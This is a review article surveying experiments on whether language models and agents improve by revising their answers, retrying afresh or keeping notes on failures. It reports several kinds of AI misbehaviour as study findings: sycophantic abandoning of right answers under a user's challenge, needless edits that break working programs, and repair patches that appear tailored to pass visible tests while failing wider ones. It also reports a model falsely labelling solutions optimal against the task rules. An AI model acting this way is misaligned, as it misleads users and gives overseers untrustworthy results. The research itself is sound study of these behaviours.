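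Zhang reasonably calls the gate results exploratory. Zhang could not match all of them to the saved settings that produced them, or confirm that the gates never saw the test questions during fitting. Some older versions of the training program chose the gate's threshold using the validation data supplied to them, which can make a gate look better than it is. Three gates are recorded as revising every answer, but their recorded accuracy differs from that of revising every answer, so at least one figure must be wrong in each case. Zhang could check complete records of the first and revised answers for only two combinations, both on GSM8K. The study also left out the leading commercial models.

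### Answers that are easier to check than to find

A second pass can improve an answer if the model checks answers more reliably than it produces them. Stav and colleagues tested this with satisfiability puzzles, which consist of a list of conditions such as "x1 is true or x2 is false". The task is to make each variable true or false so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the list.

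Revision helped all five models on these puzzles. Accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. On average, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors. It rarely made a right answer wrong, since checking a right answer against the list of conditions reveals nothing to fix.

Some of the gain may come from better instructions, a problem similar to the one in the Self-Refine experiment. The first prompt asked for values that satisfied every condition, but only the revision prompt told the model to check the conditions one by one. The study also didn't test whether using the extra computation for fresh attempts would have worked better.

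Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning task. They asked two other language models to rate how easy each task's answers were to check and how much reasoning it needed. Tasks rated higher on either measure tended to gain more from revision, with rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning (1 means two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated). Logic-grid puzzles gained 16 points and calculations with times and dates gained 13, while film recommendations lost 4 and spotting sarcasm lost 3. But completing sequences of brackets, the task with the most checkable answers, gained only 3 points, and a geometry task that needed a lot of reasoning lost 2. The models' initial accuracy had almost no relation to the gain.

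On hard questions, an apparent gain from revision can come from guessing again. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 13.5% to 20.0% after it revised its answers. It corrected 17% of its wrong answers but changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones. If these rates stayed the same, further revisions would bring its accuracy to about 22%, roughly what random guessing gives on questions with four or five options.

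Another test used Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help another pick out certain words. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. It seems to have changed its clues just because it was asked to reconsider. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and its score improved, so frequent changes don't always lower the score.

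### Room to reason before the final answer

Researchers who study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, often measure caving, the number of right answers a model abandons under pressure. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) also measured repairs, the number of wrong answers a model corrects. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and a simulated user responded to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This response gave the model no information about whether its answer was right, since it was always the same. The model then wrote a reply and gave its final answer.

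Lee varied the maximum reply length. The table shows three pairs of runs on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Damage rate | Repair rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
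| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

Allowing longer replies raised the repair rate a great deal and changed the damage rate much less. Even with the higher limit, Qwen3-4B abandoned 39% of its right answers when its reply hit that limit, compared with 12% when it finished. Harder questions probably lead to longer replies, so the limit may not explain all of that difference.

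Lee read the models' first answers directly from the probabilities of the four options, so the models had no chance to reason until the long reply. Lee didn't run a version in which the models reasoned at length before their first answer, which might have produced the same improvement without any challenge. The results show that a short reply can make a model look worse at reconsidering than it is, but they don't show that reconsidering works better than reasoning before the first answer.

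Reply length may also help explain the FlipFlop results. Laban and colleagues limited replies to 200 tokens, but half of the replies to a challenge were 36 words or fewer, so the 2023 models usually stopped well before the limit. They changed their answers without much reasoning even when they had some room for it.

Lee also tested whether one could predict, before challenging a model, that it would abandon a right answer. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the model's confidence in its first answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.80 which right answers it would abandon. Adding the model's internal activations raised this to 0.84. Yet the model still abandoned 11% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

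### Fixing bugs that may not exist

The same problems appear when a coding model reviews a program repeatedly. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, took 800 correct and incorrect programs submitted to programming contests. They had two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, check each program for bugs, edit it and check again. Each time, the model was given only the current version, and the prompt allowed it to report that there were no bugs.

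In one version, the model tried to fix a single bug per turn. At temperature zero, in runs that began with a correct program, each of Gemini's turns broke 29% of working programs and repaired 6% of faulty ones. Rewriting the whole file each turn was safer. In runs that began with a faulty program, each of Gemini's rewrites broke 7% of working programs and repaired 10% of faulty ones. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a full rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a small edit in one place may require another elsewhere.

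Many runs with small edits never settled. In one, Gemini changed the formula for the length of a piece of text from "l − k + 1" to "l − k", although its explanation supported "l − k + 1". On the next turn it changed the formula back, while explaining why "l − k + 1" was wrong. The model couldn't see its earlier edits, so it couldn't detect that it was repeating itself.

The test was harder than most real programming because the models saw neither test results nor a description of what the program was supposed to do. They could only judge whether the code looked right, so the low repair rates are unsurprising. The missing information doesn't justify edits that made the code worse, though, because a model that doesn't know what a program is for has little reason to change how it works.

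Wang-Lin and colleagues also calculated the average difference in Qwen's internal activations between programs it confidently judged to be faulty and programs it confidently judged to be fine. When they subtracted a multiple of this difference from the activations while Qwen was reviewing code, it stopped making edits, so it left all the correct programs intact but repaired none of the faulty ones. When they added it instead, Qwen found fault with a program that only prints "Hello, World!", citing a "deprecated namespace". The signal tracks whether Qwen judges a program to be faulty, whether or not it is.

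Lee found a similar trade-off when using activations to make Qwen3-4B keep its answers, which reduced good changes as well as bad ones. In a version of the test with no room for reasoning, this cut the damage rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the repair rate from 13.8% to 1.5%.

### The reviewer's blind spots

A model reviews its own answer with the same knowledge and habits that produced it. If it didn't consider a password made only of spaces while fixing a login page, it may well miss that case during the review too. Review is better at catching slips, such as an error in addition, because the model may not make the same slip twice.

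Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared models with people on the same revision tasks. Both answered once and then again with their first answer in view. In one task, they identified which of four explanations matched a given answer to a mathematics question. The average accuracy of the human participants, who were non-expert online workers, rose from 83% to 88% after revision. The accuracy of each of the five main models changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, lost 0.4 and 1.1 points. In another task, guessing the rating that went with a film review, revision reduced the squared error of the human guesses by 18% but increased every model's by 5% to 29%.

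Tao and colleagues then ran each test ten times to compare revisions with fresh attempts. On the mathematics task, four of the five models did about equally well either way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 2 points worse when revising. On questions about the order of events, Claude did nearly 2 points better when revising. They write that no model improved significantly over fresh attempts, but by their own figures, this gain was statistically significant. Still, seeing the first answer made little difference overall on these two tasks.

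They explain this by saying that a model can't become less uncertain about the right answer without new information from outside. This can't be the whole explanation, because the human participants received no new information either and still improved. A satisfiability puzzle also contains everything needed to solve it, so a second pass can help by doing work the solver hasn't done yet.

The experiment gave most of the models little opportunity to do such work. The required format put the answer first, followed by a comment of one or two sentences, so a model that doesn't reason before replying had to answer before doing any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which does reason first, gained only half a point on the mathematics task, but it had started at 95%. The wording of the prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with an earlier answer, also mattered. When Tao and colleagues asked the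 models to change an answer on the film reviews only if they could identify a specific error, the models revised much less and their accuracy fell less, though it still fell.

The best evidence of blind spots comes from a version in which Tao and colleagues told the model whether its answer to the mathematics question was wrong. Guessing among the three remaining options would be right 33% of the time. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B were right only 17% of the time, so even when told they were wrong, they tended to repeat their answer or choose another wrong one. GPT-4o did no better than guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better, at 37% and 41%. Even without being told, the models changed wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones, so they could detect some of their errors but often could not find a better answer.

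Tao and colleagues also compared the models' explanations with those they typically gave when starting afresh. The explanations were more similar to these after revision, as if the model had drifted back to its usual way of answering. The human explanations showed no such drift.

### Are a stronger model's errors harder to repair?

Under Li's error depth hypothesis, a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to repair. Shallow errors are mistakes in calculation, which a model can correct by checking its working. Deep errors come from misunderstanding the question or choosing the wrong approach, so checking the steps doesn't help.

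Li tested three older models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 got 66% right, and 62% of its errors were calculation mistakes. DeepSeek-Chat got 94% right, and only 22% of its errors were calculation mistakes. As the hypothesis predicts, DeepSeek-Chat had the lower repair rate, but it made only 30 errors and repaired 5 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which contains GPT-3.5's entire interval. The models also classified their own errors, and a model that misunderstood a question may not detect the misunderstanding.

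In this test too, how often a model recognised its errors was a poor guide to how often it repaired them. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong and repaired 27% of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% but repaired 29%, presumably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even when the model sees no error in the old one. With up to three rounds of checking, GPT-3.5 repaired 68% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 61%. Li asked for revisions only of wrong answers, so these figures exclude any right answers that the same procedure would have spoiled.

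Results from newer models give the hypothesis mixed support. In the tests by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate of the five models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. It repaired 9% of its errors on questions with short written answers, the lowest rate of the five, and 25% on multiple-choice questions, the second highest. It stood out on both for rarely changing right answers to wrong ones. On the written questions, its damage rate was 0.5%, compared with 24% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and its accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.3%. With Haiku's damage rate, its accuracy would have fallen by about 17 points.

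## Starting afresh or repairing the failed attempt

An agent knows that its attempt was wrong when a test fails, a judge rejects a solution or an online shop refuses an order. Revising the attempt can't spoil a right answer, so the damage rate no longer matters. The better choice between a fresh attempt and a revision is the one more likely to succeed for the same effort.

Agents that work over many steps often combine starting afresh with repair by resetting the files or the website and trying again with notes on the failed attempt. In Reflexion, a well-known 2023 method, the agent writes a short lesson after each failure and reads its lessons before the next attempt.

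### The equal-budget control

A score that rises after feedback doesn't show that the feedback helped, because some retries succeed without any. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, solved 56.6% of 378 short Python tasks on its first attempt. Its score rose to 68.8% when it could revise each failed program up to eight times with the test results in view, and to 74.9% when it could make up to eight fresh attempts instead.

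A fair comparison starts both methods from the same failed attempts and gives them the same number of retries. The sampling temperature also has to be high enough for fresh attempts to differ, and Verma set it to 0.8. Because attempts can vary in length, the same number of attempts can take different amounts of computation, so a careful study reports both the number of attempts and the computation used.

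A model revising a failed program receives its old code, notice that the code is wrong and details of how it failed. Even a fair comparison doesn't show which of these matters. To separate them, Verma used a placebo that gave the model its failed program and a notice that it was incorrect, but no test results. The table shows the share of tasks that each of three sizes of the model solved within eight retries.

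| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only (fresh attempt) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong (placebo) | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models scored 6 to 7 points lower when they saw the failed program. The test results added at most 2.6 points to the placebo score, and the difference was not statistically significant at any model size. At 7B, the scores were too close to tell the four methods apart. Fresh attempts also used the fewest output tokens at every size, while diagnosing the failure first used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many.

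### Anchoring on a failed program

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, where a model shown its failed program tends to make small edits even when the whole approach is wrong. To measure this, Verma scored how similar the text of each attempt was to the one before it, from 0 to 1. Showing the model its failed program raised the average similarity by 0.30 to 0.38. Between 33% and 68% of these retries were near copies, with a similarity above 0.95, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts.

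Longer prompts alone don't explain the loss, since scores did not change significantly when Verma added two solved programs from other tasks. Asking the model for a diagnosis first reduced the similarity somewhat, and for the 3B and 7B models this worked best of the three methods that showed the model its failed program.

Verma repeated the experiment with a second family of models and found that the loss shrank as first-attempt accuracy rose. The correlation was 0.96, but across only six configurations, two of which were the same model at different numerical precision. Verma argues that a stronger model's failed program is a better starting point. But part of the trend arises because a weaker model has more failed tasks on which to lose points. The loss was about 17% of failed tasks for both the weakest model (20% first-attempt accuracy) and Qwen 3B (60%). It was clearly smaller only for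 the two strongest models, at 11% and 7%.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested even smaller models on harder cases, using 290 task-model pairs where eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each method then had four more attempts. Fresh attempts solved 26 of the 290, while revisions that showed the model only its failed program solved 8. Adding facts from running the tests raised this to 26, but adding generic bullet points in the same layout raised it only to 11. Unlike Verma's models, these therefore seem to have used the content of the test results, but this only made up for the harm done by showing them the failed program. In a small separate sample, the generic bullet points did better than the real facts.

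Stronger models can do better at repairing failed attempts. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested four models on *HumanEval*, another set of short Python tasks. Three of them solved at least as many tasks with up to five revisions guided by error messages as with five fresh attempts. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, solved fewer by revising. Revising used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, though some of this saving may have come from stopping as soon as a revision passed.

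### Does it help to know where the fault is?

A revision might work better if the model changed only the faulty lines. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested this using a standard formula that scores each line of a program by which tests run it:

suspicion = n_f / √(N_f × (n_f + n_p)).

Here N_f is the number of failing tests, and n_f and n_p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. If there are two failing tests and only those two run a line, its score is 1. If six passing tests also run it, the score falls to 0.5.

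Jha removed the most suspicious lines from a failed program and had the model fill the gap, 16 times for each program. As a control, the model also filled gaps of the same length elsewhere in the program. In the third method, the model wrote 16 fresh programs.

Visible tests rarely provided enough information to locate the fault. Three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters produced 488 failed programs, but the formula could pick out a small enough group of lines in only 44 of them. Another 212 passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones, so an agent with only the visible tests wouldn't have known they were wrong.

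Jha therefore also used hidden tests to locate suspicious lines in 177 programs. Within 16 attempts, starting afresh succeeded for 49 of these programs, editing the suspicious lines for 12 and editing random lines elsewhere for 2. Fresh attempts did significantly better than targeted edits for two of the three models, both from the Qwen family, with no clear difference for the third, Gemma. They also did significantly better for a fourth model, from another company. The advantage of editing suspicious lines over random ones was not significant for any single model.

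In 49% of the targeted edits, the model wrote back exactly the code that Jha had removed, which suggests that the surrounding program anchors the model too. A targeted edit took 22 tokens on average, compared with 371 for a fresh program, so 16 edits used slightly fewer tokens than one fresh attempt. But those 16 edits fixed only 6.8% of the programs, while a single fresh attempt succeeded 10.1% of the time. Larger edits also did worse than a fresh attempt.

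The model filled each gap from the surrounding code, without seeing the test results. Jha's experiment therefore measures how much it helps to know where a fault probably is, but gives little evidence about the benefit of knowing what is wrong.

### Notes carried from one attempt to the next

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways for agents to keep notes on their failures. Reflexion adds a lesson after each failure, Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a single sheet of advice, and ACE adds entries to a growing playbook. Bai and colleagues adapted the last two, which normally carry advice between different tasks. The agents had six attempts at each task, and all methods shared the first attempt. MiniWoB has small tasks on web pages, and WebShop requires finding and buying a product that fits a description. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

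| Tasks and model | No notes | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 89.4% |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | 46% | 59% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | 39% | 45% |

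No method beat retrying without notes in every one of the six settings, but notes came out ahead in 11 of the 18 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. The effect of notes depended heavily on the model. On WebShop, every kind of notes helped DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 nano but hurt GLM. In one WebShop task, an agent with Reflexion's lessons failed all six times, while the agent without notes tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt.

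Bai and colleagues also reran two of Reflexion's original tests and varied how often the agent saw its lessons. On 134 household tasks in AlfWorld, a text-based game, agents that always saw their lessons solved 76.1% within six attempts, and agents that never saw them solved 74.6%. Agents whose lessons were hidden at random a quarter of the time solved 81.3%. On 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining several facts, agents with lessons were one or two questions ahead of agents without them in the second to fourth attempts but finished one behind. These differences are too small to mean much.

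Bai and colleagues tried five such schedules. The best recovered 33 of the 58 AlfWorld tasks that had failed at first, and the five together recovered 49. They interpret this as a trade-off between using past experience and exploring. But five runs of a single schedule would also recover more tasks than one run, so this result doesn't show how much varying the schedule contributed.

In AlfWorld, agents exactly repeated the failed sequence of actions in about 38% of later attempts when they couldn't see their lessons, and in 11% when they could. None of the exact repeats succeeded. Verma found the reverse in code, where showing a model its failed program made copies more common. If an agent's attempts vary little, a note about what has already failed can make it explore more.

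Bai and colleagues used this idea in VEX², which prompts a model to list alternative strategies after a failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. After one failed purchase, with five attempts left, the model allotted three to a different product, two to checking the options on the current one and none to repeating the purchase. VEX² beat retrying without notes in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, although GLM's gains were within the margin of error. The comparison held the number of attempts equal, but not the number of model calls.

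### What notes changed when agents repaired real bugs

In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 75 real bugs from open-source Python projects to test notes. GPT-5.4 mini made six attempts at each bug and failed 181 times. It then retried each failure under five conditions, always starting from the original code.

| Notes on the failed attempt | Share of failures fixed |
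|---|---|
| None | 29.8% |
| Failing tests and error messages, extracted automatically | 35.4% |
| A lesson written by the model | 37.2% |
| The transcript | 39.2% |
| The lesson and the extracted test information | 39.8% |

The gains of 5.5 to 9.9 points were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The confidence intervals run from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 19, so notes might help a lot or not at all. The transcript appeared to add 18.6 points over the first 46 tasks, but on the remaining 29, retries with the transcript did 5.9 points worse than those without notes.

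The notes seem to have affected whether the agent made an edit more than the quality of the edit. Without notes, 31% of retries ended with no Python file changed, compared with 14% with the transcript. Among retries that edited a file changed by the official fix, 44% succeeded without notes and 46% with the transcript. The harness allowed only eight actions per attempt, and an agent allowed more might give up less often.

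Some apparent repairs failed other tests that the official fix passes. This happened in 11 of the 71 successful retries with the transcript, but only 3 of the 54 without notes. When only repairs that passed the wider tests are counted, the transcript's gain falls from 9.4 points to 5.0, while the lesson's stays at 7.2. One possible reason is that an agent that has seen exactly how a patch failed the visible tests writes the next patch to satisfy those tests.

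Ye and colleagues then added a condition in which the agent was told only that an earlier attempt had failed. On 156 of the failures, GPT-5.4 mini fixed 28% without notes, 31% when told only of the failure, and 43% with the transcript of the earlier attempt. In the same three conditions, the larger GPT-5.4 fixed 48%, 41% and 58% of its own 85 failures. The difference between having the transcript and being told only of the failure was significant only for the smaller model. This suggests that seeing what was tried can help more than just knowing that it failed.

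### Learning only that the answer was wrong

Telling a model only that its answer was wrong narrows the options most when there are few possible answers. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, small models' accuracy rose by an average of 2.45 points when they answered again after being told that their first answer was wrong. The gain averaged 4.8 points on yes/no questions about sports, but only about 1 point on two sets of word problems with numerical answers.

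The same models also wrote hints for themselves while looking at the official answer, which the hints were not allowed to reveal. Answering again with a hint raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points, only about 2 more than the bare notice. Many of the hints were vague or illogical. Even when they could see the right answer, these models often couldn't explain their mistakes in a way that helped them.

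General self-criticism did little better in a more open-ended task. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, without copying any from published tests. A well-known example of such a question gives the total price of a bat and a ball and the difference between their prices, and asks for the ball's price. Only 23% of the models' questions met the requirements at first, and this rose to 44% after the models replaced the failed ones.

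Much of this gain came from simply trying again. Models that replaced their failed questions without any self-criticism did about as well as those that first wrote keywords or instructions for themselves. Models that first explained their mistake did somewhat better. In 85% of the cases where a second attempt failed, it failed for the same kind of reason as the first, compared with the 75% expected by chance given how common each kind of failure was.

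Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the models' self-criticism rarely leads them to correct the specific fault. But their figures don't show that reflection causes the repetition, because failed replacements written without self-criticism repeated the original kind of fault 89% of the time. The models seem to have had faults, such as copying existing questions, that neither method removed.

### Feedback that names the defect

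Revision works best when feedback identifies a specific mistake. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs to solve optimisation problems, such as choosing where to build warehouses. Each program had to use a prescribed method to break the problem into smaller ones, finish within 60 seconds, satisfy a judge model that read the code, and come within 1% of the best known value.

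Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. The models then retried in two ways, each with up to nine more attempts. In one, they started afresh. In the other, called reflection, they read the failed program, its output and the judge's explanation, wrote advice, and then revised the program using that advice.

Retries with reflection succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% for fresh attempts. These figures slightly exaggerate the difference, because fresh attempts left more tasks unsolved, so more of their later retries were on hard tasks. On the first retry, reflection solved 94 of the 119 failed tasks (79%) and fresh attempts solved 67 (56%). By the tenth attempt the totals were 117 and 110, so reflection's advantage had shrunk from 27 tasks to 7.

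Reflection helped more when the feedback explained what was wrong. After the judge rejected a program's method and explained why, the next revision succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When a program's result missed the target, the feedback didn't explain why, and the next revision succeeded in 25 of 64 cases. Most of GPT-6 Luna's failures were of this second kind. Within three attempts, it solved 75 of the 81 tasks with reflection and 76 without.

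The judge most often rejected a method because the program labelled its solution optimal without proving it. The task instructions prohibited this, but Claude Sonnet 5 did it in 92 of the 96 cases. On one task it made this mistake in all ten fresh attempts, but corrected it on the first revision after reading the judge's explanation. Fresh attempts rarely help with a mistake that a model makes nearly every time.

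Much of the overall result depends on this one model and this one rule. If Cheng and colleagues had accepted the unproven claims, reflection's lead after one retry would have been 8 tasks instead of 27. They also had no placebo, so they can't separate the effect of the judge's explanation from the effect of seeing the previous program. Reflection used more tokens for nine of the eleven models with comparable records.

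Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, found a similar advantage for specific feedback in 536 failed runs by teams of agents working on web tasks. They replayed each run up to a faulty step, told the agents what had gone wrong there and let them continue. One intervention of this kind repaired 20% of the runs, whereas restarting the whole task repaired at most 7% within three attempts, with or without general self-criticism. But the models ran at temperature zero, which gives fresh attempts little chance to differ, and 68% of plain reruns reproduced the same failure.

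This kind of experiment also needs a control that resumes the run without any correction. In *MASIF* (2026), resuming alone rescued 42% of failed runs on one set of mathematics problems, and correcting the faulty step had no clear additional benefit. Corrections did rescue more runs in four of the seven configurations tested, but a stronger model wrote the corrections, so they may have contributed knowledge that the original agents lacked.

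Evidence in the record of a failed run can also help, but how much varies. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) reports that agents recovered more often when the record contained a visible error that they could correct locally. But one question-answering benchmark supplied 85% of those cases, and recovery rates differed widely between benchmarks.

### A diagnosis has to be right

In most real tasks no judge explains the mistake, so the agent has to diagnose it. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,821 recorded attempts at tasks such as text games and web shopping, annotated with what went wrong. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 had to say whether each attempt contained a failure, at which steps it occurred and what caused it. Both models usually detected the failure, but they got all three answers right for fewer than 30% of the attempts. They most often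 got the cause wrong.

They then tested whether agents avoided a similar mistake after seeing a recorded failure. For mistakes in single actions, agents avoided the mistake 48.5% of the time when the model's diagnosis was fully correct and 37.3% of the time otherwise. The published figures imply that when the model located the failure but misidentified its cause, agents avoided the mistake only about 21% of the time. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since failures are easier to locate in some than in others.

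For 93% of failures in the Python repair study, the model's lesson named a file that the official fix changes. But retries succeeded only slightly more often when the lesson listed such a file first, 38% of the time compared with 35%. Together with Jha's results, this suggests that knowing where to look helps a retry much less than knowing what to change.

### Choosing how to retry

To choose between starting afresh and revising a failed attempt, an agent needs to estimate the chance that a fresh attempt will succeed and the chance that its diagnosis of the failure is right. Suppose a revision succeeds 90% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. If the diagnosis is right with probability c, the revision succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8c. A fresh attempt with a 30% chance of success is then better only if c is below 25%, while one with a 60% chance is better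 if c is below 62.5%. Because a stronger model's fresh attempts succeed more often, it needs a more reliable diagnosis to justify revising, though its diagnoses are also likely to be more reliable.

A failed revision should lower the agent's confidence in its diagnosis (c). If c was 50%, it falls to 10% after one failure, and another revision based on the same diagnosis has only an 18% chance of success. An agent whose fresh attempts succeed 30% of the time should therefore start again. This fits Anthropic's advice to clear the conversation after repeated failed corrections.

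To estimate whether a fresh attempt will succeed, an agent needs to know whether its mistake was a slip or one it makes nearly every time. A single failure can't show which, but several fresh attempts that fail in the same way suggest a recurring mistake. More attempts are then unlikely to help, and the agent would do better to look for specific feedback. If the attempts fail in different ways, it has more reason to keep sampling.

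The agent also has to judge whether either kind of retry is worthwhile. In the Python study, 63 of the 181 failures stayed unsolved under all five conditions, and 17 were solved under every one. The choice of notes accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in outcomes. Five failures don't prove that the model can't fix a bug, since a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Still, those 63 failures took up 315 of the 905 retries.

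## Reconsidering within one line of reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning that leads to a correct answer on problems with known solutions. While reasoning, the model may check a step, abandon an approach or solve the whole problem again by another method. It therefore decides many times whether to try again, without the new prompt that starts a revision of a finished answer. The reasoning ends when the model outputs a special marker, so the model also samples the decision to stop from its next-token probabilities.

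### How often checking changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 chains of reasoning from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find every line that proposed an answer, and people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of its choices. They counted everything after the first proposed answer as reflection.

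Over 90% of reflections only repeated the previous candidate answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These shares understate how useful reflection is, because many first candidates were already right and each repeat of an answer counts as another confirmation. A further experiment gives a better idea of how often reflection fixes a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to spot candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one.

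| Problem set | Accuracy, full working | Accuracy, stopped at first candidate | Tokens saved per problem | Points lost per 1,000 tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 2,843 | 1.1 |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 4,847 | 0.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 5,445 | 0.8 |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 4,154 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 5,334 | 1.1 |

Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. If the detector worked perfectly, continuing past the first candidate corrected about a fifth of the wrong answers, after subtracting any right answers it changed to wrong ones.

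Kang and colleagues also found that models reflected more on easier problems, and concluded that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. But reflecting more on easier problems may not be a mistake. In the table, reflection raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as much per token on Math500, the easiest set, as on AIME 2025, the hardest.

The measure also leaves out every correction made before the first candidate. If a model catches an arithmetic slip halfway through a solution, the measure counts the correction as part of a good first try. Two small models gained about 4 points when they trained on workings with six candidate answers instead of one, and nearly all of the gain came from better first candidates, so some of it could come from better checking along the way. Training on more examples in which a wrong candidate became right did not produce a similar gain. The models corrected a wrong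 candidate only about 4% to 6% of the time, whether all of their training examples contained such a correction or none did.

Kang and colleagues then tried to predict which problems would benefit from reflection. They trained a small classifier to predict, from the problem's text alone, whether the model's reasoning would contain a correction. If it predicted one, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate answer. This recovered about 24% of the lost accuracy but used about 18% of the saved tokens. Letting a random 18% of problems run to the end would have done almost as well, so the problem's text seems to have been a weak predictor.

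### Errors planted in the working

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it fails to detect the mistake or because it lacks the knowledge to correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same wrong answer in the user's message in one version and in the model's own reply in the other. Some of the mistakes were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3.

Tsui defines the blind spot by dividing the model's accuracy after its "own" error by its accuracy after the user's error, then subtracting the result from 1. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its "own" has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better with errors in their own text than with errors in the user's.

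Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the average blind spot by 89%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. Tsui traces the difference between ordinary and reasoning models to their training data. In five common training sets for ordinary models, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hmm". In two large sets of reasoning traces, the typical example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

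Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. The model has to write a new reply after an error in the user's message, but it can just end its turn after an error in its own reply. "Wait" makes ending the turn less natural. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who appears to have made the error from the effect of where it falls in the conversation.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, were more optimistic. They let each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model introduce an error, and then let the original model continue as if it had written the altered text. The errors included moving a decimal point and swapping multiplication for division. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems.

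| Model | No planted error | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
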